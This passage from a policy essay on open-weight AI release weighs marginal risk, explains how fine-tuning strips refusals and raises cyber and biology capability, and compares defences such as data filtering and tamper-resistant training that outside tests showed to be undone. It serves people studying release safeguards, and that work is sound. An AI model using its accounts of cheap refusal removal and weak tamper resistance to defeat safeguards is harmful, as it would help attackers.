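5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

By this standard, six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves. They found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. They found more added risk from fake sexual images, because open models let people without special skills make images of a particular person and the available defences looked weak.

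The finding on software flaws depended on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had used an open model to automate the search for such flaws. Since then, an open-weight model has completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself. The method still works, but the assessment needs redoing before the finding is cited today.

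How much risk a new model adds also depends on the baseline. It might add little compared with the best model people can already download, but a lot compared with offering the same model only through a monitored service. Kapoor and colleagues allow either comparison, provided the reviewer checks how well the monitored service's safeguards work. They also warn against basing a release decision on their framework alone, since it doesn't cover how the risks compare with the benefits, what is lost by withholding a model, or dangers nobody has thought of.

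### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on it

OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do so little after making the weights public. In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of these models came close to the released gpt-oss, and the researchers concluded that the marginal risk was minimal.

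In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, its own closed model. The comparison shows that people could already pay to use a more capable model, but not whether they could already download one. OpenAI can also ban people who misuse o3, so an open-weight model with the same score would still carry more risk.

Thinking Machines likewise asked whether releasing Inkling's weights would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. It calls a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of running and customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models that were at least as strong.

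Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach depends on "a moving target". Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also complain of a lack of outside oversight. That is fair of the decision to release, although outside reviewers did examine OpenAI's method.

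The models available for comparison changed even during OpenAI's own testing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so SecureBio didn't compare gpt-oss with either. Each strong new release reduces the marginal risk of later releases without making anyone safer.

### Fine-tuning only one of the models

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and compared it with rivals that had no such training. To see what this does to the result, let $s$ be a model's score with its refusals removed and $g$ the gain from training it for the dangerous task. For a candidate $c$ and a rival $r$, the lead that matters is

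$$(s_c+g_c)-(s_r+g_r).$$

OpenAI's method measures $(s_c+g_c)-s_r$, which is too large by $g_r$, the gain the rival would have made.

In an invented example, the candidate scores 40 and the rival 42 before training, and training would add 15 points to the candidate and 14 to the rival. OpenAI's method compares 55 with 42, which puts the candidate 13 points ahead. If both were trained, the rival would lead by one point, 56 to 55. Leaving the rival untrained therefore makes the candidate look more dangerous compared with the rival than it is. It also hides some of the existing danger, because 42 is 14 points too low as a measure of what adversaries can already do.

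Comparing a trained candidate with an untrained rival errs on the side of caution about marginal risk. If the candidate barely wins, its real lead is probably even smaller. Wallace and colleagues make this argument, saying that most differences in set-up favoured their own model. The argument requires that they trained gpt-oss well, since poor training would make $g_c$ too small and could cancel the error. It also doesn't show that absolute risk is low, because they acknowledge underestimating what the rivals could do at worst.

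Their one partial correction was to test Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that is apparently DeepSeek R1 with browsing added, to estimate how much a web browser would help a rival model. This is an easy way to improve a baseline, but Perplexity built the service for general research, so its score is probably still lower than an adversary could reach.

Thinking Machines had a different problem, because it only removed Inkling's refusals and so measured roughly $s_c-s_r$. That figure can be too high or too low, and the error is the difference between the two models' gains from training. Suppose two models both score 42 without refusals, but training would add 25 points to the candidate and only 10 to the rival. The comparison would show a tie, even though the candidate would lead by 15 points once an adversary had trained both models. Differences of that size do occur. The three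 Qwen models in Feyospace-v1 gained between 8.7 and 41.5 points from security training.

The remedy is to give the strongest competing downloadable model the same training and tools. OpenAI says it didn't have the capacity to do this for every model it compared, but doing it for one would have been enough to show both the candidate's real lead and how much an adversary could already do. The developer already has the data and training code, so the main additional need is compute, which could be considerable if the competing model is much larger than the candidate.

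### How small steps add up

A series of releases can reach a dangerous level of capability even if each adds very little. In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model in January scores 40 on a test, and experts agree that a model scoring 60 would let unskilled people carry out a serious attack.

| Release | Best open model before | New model | Added by this release | Added since January |
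|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 44 | 47 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 47 | 51 | 4 | 11 |
| D | 51 | 55 | 4 | 15 |
| E | 55 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| F | 58 | 62 | 4 | 22 |

Each of the six developers can truthfully report adding no more than four points. F crosses the threshold even though it added no more than A did.

Ordinary tests would probably miss each individual increase. If the scores are percentages on 300 unrelated tasks, the standard error of the difference between two of these models is about four points. A four-point rise is then hard to distinguish from no rise, while the 22-point rise since January is more than five standard errors. A rule that permits any model not measurably more dangerous than the last one would permit all six.

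Fine-tuning speeds this up because it also raises the baseline between releases. If a security company trains model B on synthetic trajectories and publishes a version that scores 54, developer D's model, which scores 55, adds one point instead of four. D's release then looks safer because of someone else's fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues raise this objection in OpenAI's own paper. They ask developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to high or critical danger "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI also assessed the absolute risk of gpt-oss by checking whether the model had reached its threshold for high risk.

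A reviewer can guard against the problem by comparing each candidate with the best model available on a fixed past date as well as with the latest one. In the table, the fixed-date comparison would have shown an 11-point rise by release C. Setting a danger level in advance protects better, but reviewers must agree on which score means real danger, and the evidence connecting scores to harm is still limited.

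### When an equal model is already public

Suppose that after release F, a seventh developer, G, has a model that also scores 62. G can reasonably say that withholding it would achieve almost nothing, because attackers would use F instead, while defenders and researchers would lose whatever else G's model offers. The absolute risk is high whether or not G publishes, so it is more a reason to strengthen defences, and to have been stricter earlier, than a reason to stop G.

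That reply is convincing within its scope, but it doesn't help A to F, because each of them released a model slightly better than anything people could already download. The developer of the leading open-weight model can say only that nearly equal models exist, which is the case the accumulation argument addresses.

The equal model also has to be publicly available already. A developer who expects a competitor to release one in five months can still give defenders those five months by waiting. If several developers hold comparable models and each releases because the others might, the first to release can't argue that an equal model was already available.

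Models with equal scores can also differ in price. The UK's AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and AISI notes that real computing costs may differ. Similarly, if a new open-weight model needs much less hardware than an existing one with the same skill, more people can use that skill.

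G would also need to show that its model gains no more from fine-tuning than F does, and that the two are equally capable in every relevant area of risk. A model that matches F in cybersecurity may be much more capable than F in biology.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most open-weight models come out after closed models that can already do the same things. AISI treats this delay as time to prepare, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to fix weaknesses before everyone has the same capability without safeguards. The table shows recent estimates of the delay.

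| Source | Open model | Months behind closed models | What was compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 | 70 separate cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 | A long simulated network attack |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 | 70 separate cyber tasks |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 | A long simulated network attack |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch's index of cyber capability |
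| AISI's trends report | Open models in general | 4–8 | General capability, using outside data |

The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the general figure from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed since. Epoch's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 does not suggest that the gap is still narrowing, though the two organisations use different tests.

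The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated network attack. Kimi K3, released about three months later in July, also completed it. But it succeeded in only one of ten runs, while UK AISI and CAISI report six and seven successes for the two most reliable closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

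A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much capability a release would add, because closed models don't improve at a steady pace. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described the institute's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke through the network every time a run finished. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it.

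An open-weight model that matched GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be harmless on that network, while one that matched GPT-6 Astra would break in every time. If open models caught up with GPT-6 Astra after the usual few months, the lag would be the same, but that release would add far more danger than the previous one. The institute had warned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the closed models' latest jumps.

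### Whether fine-tuning could close part of the gap

These lags don't account for fine-tuning, which could make the real gap smaller. On CyberGym, Yang and colleagues' training lifted Qwen 3.5 above two open models that had scored well above it before training, so on that kind of task, training improved the score more than switching to either of those models would have.

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with Kimi K3. Its ExploitBench score is about 44 points below the American average, so training that raised it to 50% would close about 41% of the gap. How likely that is depends on why the model falls short. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason, meaning Kimi K3 learned partly from other models' outputs. Closed models often block exploit development, so those outputs may have contained few working exploits. In that case, synthetic trajectories could supply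 the practice Kimi K3 lacks. If it instead fails because it loses track of long tasks, training on short exploits would help less. The published results fit both explanations.

An experiment could help to separate them. Evaluators would train Kimi K3 on exploits for flaws in programs other than Chrome's JavaScript engine, then run the trained and untrained versions on ExploitBench with the same tools, instructions and number of attempts. The untrained model took full control in none of the 41 tasks. If the trained one did so in six, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.03 on Fisher's exact test). Five would not quite meet the usual threshold of 0.05 (p ≈ 0.055).

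The evaluators should also run the trained model on The Last Ones. If it developed more exploits but still stopped around step 17, Kimi K3's average, training would have closed the gap for single tasks but not for long attacks.

They could express the gain in months by finding the closed model that each version matches. If the untrained version matched a closed model from December and the trained one matched a model from March, training would have added the equivalent of three months of frontier progress. A reviewer could then subtract three months from the preparation time that defenders seem to have. This comparison requires results for enough closed models to show how the frontier moved, and they would have to repeat it as better training data appeared.

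### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models turned these questions into a public dispute. On 22 July, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies shared concerns about such models. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said closer scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

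Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the open letter in favour of open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune counted 25 companies behind it at that point. Published totals differ because others kept joining. CBS News reported more than 70, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. OpenAI and Google signed over the first weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined.

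Part of the signatories' safety case is that closed models aren't safe by default, because attackers can breach or misuse them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also say that open weights let many teams examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They want policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

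Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weights models, and that forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models, a danger he considers the same whether or not the weights are open. He wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would exempt weaker ones. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

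The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Both reject a ban and want targeted measures against the improper copying of closed models through their outputs. Both also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells processors to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models too, and they signed anyway, so a company's position can't be fully predicted from its business model.

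They disagree most about when evidence is needed. Amodei has the better argument here, because by the time a harm has been demonstrated, the copies that made it possible are already on other people's computers. His forecast that biology will favour attackers is less well supported. He gives reasons but no test results, and claims only that it is "at least as likely" as the signatories' view. The signatories also have little direct evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Their comparison with open-source software is imperfect too, because a developer who learns of a flaw can send users a fix, but someone who wants a model's dangerous skill has no reason to install a version without it.

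Mandatory testing wouldn't end the dispute by itself, because someone would still have to choose what to compare each model with. If regulators blocked every model above a fixed danger level, they would also stop developers like G, whose model adds almost nothing. If they blocked only models that add a lot of dangerous capability beyond the best model available, they would approve A to F. Neither Amodei nor the signatories say which rule they would accept.

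## Reducing what fine-tuning can add

Either rule would be easier to satisfy if fine-tuning added less to a released model. Before publishing the weights, a developer can leave hazardous documents out of the original training data or train the model so that harmful fine-tuning fails. Companies whose models write synthetic data can also restrict training on those models' outputs.

### Leaving documents out

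Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which a developer trains them on trillions of tokens of general text. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. If documents containing dangerous knowledge were never in the training data, an adversary has to find them and teach the model what they contain.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on equal amounts of text. They had a language model list key terms from about 24,000 documents on threat-related biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

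The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about threat-related biology when the test scored each possible answer separately. Multiple-choice results are harder to interpret, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the original version of the test. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the subject that had been filtered out, for up to 10,000 weight updates using 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge of threats, but it quickly undid the added defences.

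Filtering didn't stop models from using information in their prompts. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, both filtered and unfiltered models did well. They point out that someone who can find such a passage could read it without a model. That is true of a single fact, but a model might still help a novice understand and combine many documents. Circuit breaking, a further defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, did keep models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

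### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much, since an adversary who can run 100 can run thousands more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length costs about $50. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues claim resistance up to 10,000 steps, the length of their longest runs. Restoring the knowledge could therefore cost more, but even $500 would be within a hobbyist's reach.

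Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also ran an experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle in much larger models, but the experiment didn't include any.

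Both estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, but good text on biological threats may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the threat-related documents and test questions they used cost their makers more than $200,000, even though the material was fairly harmless.

A teacher model could reduce that cost by writing the documents, but the adversary would have trouble telling which were correct, and test scores might not help. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with false information, hoping that training a model on the false versions would make it slower to learn the truth. Instead, the training often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at exploiting clues in the test. A higher score after training on synthetic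 text about biology is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned any correct biology.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents also discards useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing documents did.

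Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. These ratios compare models trained from scratch, so they don't measure how much computing power an adversary would need to fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject.

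Filtering out a subject might make a model worse at recognising which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. At regular intervals during pretraining, they took some of the medical documents that had been filtered out and adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

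| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

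Unlearning here means a method applied after pretraining that disrupts how the model handles a subject. In the largest model, recovery after suppression took 20 times as many tokens as recovery after document filtering alone. Suppression barely reduced performance on general text, though it reduced performance on biology slightly more.

The absolute cost was still tiny. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 2.09 million tokens need about

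$$6\times(1.03\times10^{9})\times(2.09\times10^{6})\approx1.3\times10^{16}$$

operations. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume for an H100 processor, that takes about 40 seconds, compared with about two seconds for filtering alone. The upward trend is promising, but it comes from four small models, and Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler suppression setting for the largest.

These token counts seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The results probably differ mostly because the tests did. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, whose style and vocabulary a model can pick up quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, which take longer to learn. A claim that a safeguard survives a given amount of fine-tuning means little unless the developer says what counts as recovery.

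All these filters depend on identifying hazardous text, and they will miss some of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that reserves part of the model for the hazardous subject. Training on labelled hazardous text changes mainly that part, which the developer can delete before release. Unlabelled hazardous text also affected mainly the reserved part, so the method removed more hazardous knowledge than filtering did when some labels were wrong. A developer could also keep the complete model for trusted users and publish only the reduced one.

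### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge. The developer simulates an adversary's fine-tuning, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. In outline, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda D(\theta),$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $A$, $H$ measures its harmfulness, $D$ measures damage to the model's useful abilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much that damage counts. The average covers only the attacks the developer thought to simulate. An adversary can use others.

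Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, a well-known safeguard against fine-tuning, in 2024. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that how well such safeguards appeared to work depended heavily on how researchers tested them. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, partly because earlier tests, including those by Qi and colleagues, had shown that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

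*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only tampered models that kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, a model that complied with every request but could no longer give competent answers would have looked dangerous. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

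TAR lowered the worst score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.12. But it reduced the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also show how much the choice of test matters. A defence called Booster lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, but harmfulness reached at least 0.82 against a full-strength attack, however they tuned the defence. A developer who ran only the weak test could overestimate the defence in good faith. According to Hossain and colleagues, published defences are often claimed to resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best last only several hundred.

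TamperBench measures whether models comply with harmful requests, so it doesn't test whether a defence would stop a model from learning new skills from synthetic trajectories. Such a defence would also have to allow useful fine-tuning, because people publish weights partly so that others can adapt them. That would be difficult because the same set of solved security exercises can be used for harmful or useful fine-tuning.

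As of 2026, a reviewer should treat tamper-resistant training as research rather than a working safeguard. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for keeping precise facts out of a model when those facts come from a small share of the training documents. A model is unlikely to work out the properties of a particular pathogen from texts about cooking and law. Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies that don't depend on specific facts, such as the use of toxic language.

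Even for facts, filtering works only if the developer removes enough data. In OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, halving the text from several biology datasets made no visible difference. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole fields of science, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. They find it hard to compare developers, who often don't publish how much data they removed.

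The UK AI Security Institute lists both cyber-offence and biological threats as subjects developers could filter, but none of the successful experiments it cites is on hacking. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because the same knowledge is also used for defence.

Hacking also draws on ordinary programming. A model trained without any capture-the-flag write-ups could still solve the note.txt challenge, because it would learn from general texts on computing how to list a folder, open a file and shift letters along the alphabet. Removing those texts too would ruin it as a programming assistant. Even single words are ambiguous. Rathi and Radford note that "virus" may belong to biology or computer security, depending on the context.

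An adversary can also more easily make up for a model's missing practice at cyber tasks, because the model can learn from its own successful attacks even if no document describes the method.

Cyber-Zero provides some evidence against this argument. The software-repair models in the paper started out behind ordinary models on security challenges, so programming skill alone isn't enough to do well on them. Filtering security texts from pretraining data might therefore lower a model's score at release. But the smaller repair model caught up after training on synthetic trajectories, which suggests an adversary could cheaply remove such a deficit. The comparison is indirect, because nobody had filtered security texts from either model's pretraining data.

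A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one without security texts, and then fine-tune both on the same trajectories. If the filtered model still did worse on cybersecurity tasks, filtering would have some lasting value there. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### Restricting the supply of synthetic data

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data needed for dangerous fine-tuning. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have some of that control over synthetic data, because they restrict training on their models' outputs.

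Such terms work best on organisations that have something to lose. A security company that publishes its methods and sells to other businesses has good reason to respect them, as the Cyber-Zero researchers did. Criminals have less reason to, so against them the provider has to rely on refusing dangerous requests, noticing suspicious use and closing accounts. These measures can't retrieve outputs that somebody has already saved.

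The restrictions also do nothing about teachers that people can download, such as DeepSeek-V3, which wrote Cyber-Zero's data.

An adversary without access to a closed teacher gains less from fine-tuning, but how much less varies. Going by CyberForge's results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, an adversary with only the open teacher would have lost less than a tenth of the gain in repairing C and C++ programs, but about three-quarters of the gain in unfamiliar languages.

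A reliable teacher model should matter more in biology and chemistry, where wrong examples are harder to weed out. But a provider can't prevent all useful training by blocking only hazardous answers, since training on even harmless chemistry outputs closed part of the gap to a stronger model. A ban on training with any outputs would be harder to enforce, because harmless requests look like ordinary use.

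These restrictions will probably slow some people down and make the best data more expensive. But they are a poor reason to publish weights, because the developer doesn't control other companies' policies and the weights will still be available when better open teacher models appear.

### What a developer must show

A reviewer needs to know how capable a protected model becomes at different levels of spending on fine-tuning before counting the safeguard in favour of release. Suppose a filtered model scores 20% on a test of dangerous capability, 35% after $1,000 of fine-tuning and 62% after $50,000, and experts consider 60% dangerous. The filter offers useful protection against a hobbyist but not against a professional team. The cost of fine-tuning should include data and expert labour, since computing may be the cheapest part.

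The developer should measure these figures on the model it intends to publish, because the experiments on filtering used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and some of the trends across model sizes conflict. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more.

The tests should include the best synthetic data the assumed adversary could obtain, and should evaluate the model both alone and with documents and tools. People who didn't design the safeguard should choose some of the attacks. The developer also needs to report what it filtered, how much it removed and which useful abilities suffered, with separate results for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

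The developer should compare the effort needed to defeat the safeguard with the effort needed to use a public model that already has the missing knowledge.

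## Deciding what to release and to whom

By this point a reviewer has the fine-tuned model's scores, some evidence of what they mean outside a test, and a comparison with models that people can already download. Turning all this into a decision is easier in a fixed order:

1. Set the danger threshold before anyone runs the test.
2. Take the model's score after fine-tuning instead of the released version's score.
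3. Use the upper end of the uncertainty around that score.
4. Add a margin for training data and methods that will appear after release.
5. Compare the result with public models that have had the same training.
6. Choose a form of access.

Developers should set the threshold before they see the model's score, because anyone who has already seen the score can find reasons for a threshold just above it. Publishing the threshold in advance is better still, because outsiders can then check how close the model came to it. OpenAI didn't do this for gpt-oss.

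The threshold also has to depend on the attacker. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal who wants money and doesn't mind who the victims are. Trying thousands of targets costs such an attacker little, so an agent that usually fails can still be profitable. A threshold set at reliable success would be too high for this kind of attacker, though it might be appropriate for one who has a single chance at a well-defended network.

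### A worked example

In this invented example, experts decide that releasing a model's weights would be too dangerous if the model can solve 50% of 250 cyberattack tasks with one attempt at each. The developer then tests its model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score after refusal removal | 30% |
| Score after fine-tuning | 38% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 44% |
| Upper end plus an 8-point margin | 52% |
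| Threshold | 50% |

The fine-tuned score is 12 points below the release limit, but the cautious estimate is two points above it. The model would have qualified for release if only one of the two precautions had been applied, since the upper end of the score's range is 44% without the margin, and the score itself is 46% with the margin added.

The upper end comes from the number of tasks. The standard error of a 38% score on 250 tasks is

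$$\sqrt{\frac{0.38\times0.62}{250}}\approx0.031,$$

or 3.1 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. If the developer had used 1,000 tasks and still scored 38%, the upper end would have been 41%, and the total of 49% would have passed. A developer near the limit therefore has a reason to test more thoroughly. It has to fix the number of tasks in advance, though, or it could keep adding tasks until a lucky result took it below the line. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, so the true upper end is probably somewhat higher.

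The reviewer should add the two allowances in full. Fine-tuning methods improve over time and rarely get worse, so most of the margin is an expected rise. If both allowances were independent errors, equally likely to go either way, the reviewer could combine them as $\sqrt{6^2+8^2}=10$, and the total would be 48%.

A total of 52% means the evidence is too weak to justify releasing the weights, which can't be undone. It doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, and the developer can still offer the model in other ways.

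### Who should set the margin

Fine-tuning added eight points in the example, so an eight-point margin allows for later data and methods to double the gain. Doubling is plausible, since using a stronger teacher in CyberForge produced more than twice the gain of self-training, but the choice of margin is still arbitrary. Gains in Feyospace-v1 varied so widely between models that a margin based on one model can be far too small for another.

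Retraining an older model would provide better evidence for setting the margin. Someone could repeat OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss with the best data and methods now available. The difference between the old capability gain and the new one would show how large a margin the model needed. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Repeating the test on several models would show how fast the gains grow and how much they vary.

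The reviewer also has to decide how much future progress in fine-tuning the margin should cover. Weights stay public indefinitely, but attackers have less use for a model once better ones are freely available. If that is likely to take a year, the margin should cover about a year of progress.

Developers know the most about their training methods, but they also lose money when they delay a release. Özcan and colleagues object that release decisions rest solely on developers' judgement, with no shared standards. Meta has proposed a partial remedy. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in August 2026 that the company's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. Meta also plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model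 at the time, so these criteria could soon matter.

Having directors approve the criteria is better than leaving the criteria to the team that built the model. But directors still have to look after the company's commercial interests, and most couldn't judge the quality of a fine-tuning run. A safer arrangement would be for the developer to supply evidence on how fast gains grow and for an outside body, such as a government testing institute, to set the margin before the test. Publishing the reasons for the margin would let others object if it looked too small or too large.

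Too large a margin blocks releases without protecting anyone. With a 20-point margin, the developer in the example couldn't release any model whose upper estimate was above 30%, so it would have to withhold models weaker than those people can already download. Developers who don't test would gain users from those who do, and a developer whose model was certain to fail would have little reason to run a demanding test.

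Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes American open releases as one-off events that businesses can't plan around, which is one reason they choose Chinese models. It proposes giving laboratories antitrust protection, so that they can cooperate on security, if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The evaluations would need thresholds fixed well ahead of each release date, because the pressure to pass a model grows as that date approaches.

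### Choosing a form of access

The comparison with public models shows what withholding the weights would achieve. If the strongest downloadable model reaches 39% after the same training as the model in the example, attackers already have about as much capability as the release would give them, and a reviewer could reasonably approve the release despite the failed test. If it reaches only 28%, withholding the weights keeps ten points of capability from attackers for now, and the developer can choose among more limited forms of access.

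| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored access | Send requests to a hosted model | Filter requests, close accounts, withdraw the model | People can save its outputs and train other models on them |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on the developer's computers | All of that, and inspect the training data | Data for attack and defence can look the same |
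| Access for vetted defenders and researchers | Use the model with fewer safeguards, or study its weights | Choose who takes part and on what terms | Vetting leaves out people with good reasons, and weights may leak |
| Delayed weights | Download the model after a waiting period | Cancel or postpone the release | The wait helps only if people use it to test or prepare |
| Full weights | Run and change the model without supervision | Very little | Nobody can recall the copies |

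Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages as evidence accumulates. A release might begin with a limited group sending requests to a hosted model, widen to monitored access for everyone, and then reach open weights. The company says the stages don't have to end in open weights. A developer could hold a model at one stage until defences improve.

The proposal gives defenders early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses before the public gets the model. Anthropic did this when it gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Similarly, when somebody finds a flaw in a company's software, the company customarily gets a private period to fix it. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model. Thinking Machines cites the winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

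Developers have to vet users before an emergency. Hugging Face needed a model while it was investigating a break-in, and applying for access at that point would have been little help. The UK AI Security Institute lists "know your customer" checks, in which a developer gathers information about its users, as one way to grant access selectively. Small organisations and those in other countries may struggle to pass such checks, although they may need the help most.

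Safety researchers often need to inspect a model's weights. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow refusal training is only because they could study open models directly. A developer can let vetted researchers do this work on its own computers, which carries less risk of a leak than sending each researcher a copy of the weights.

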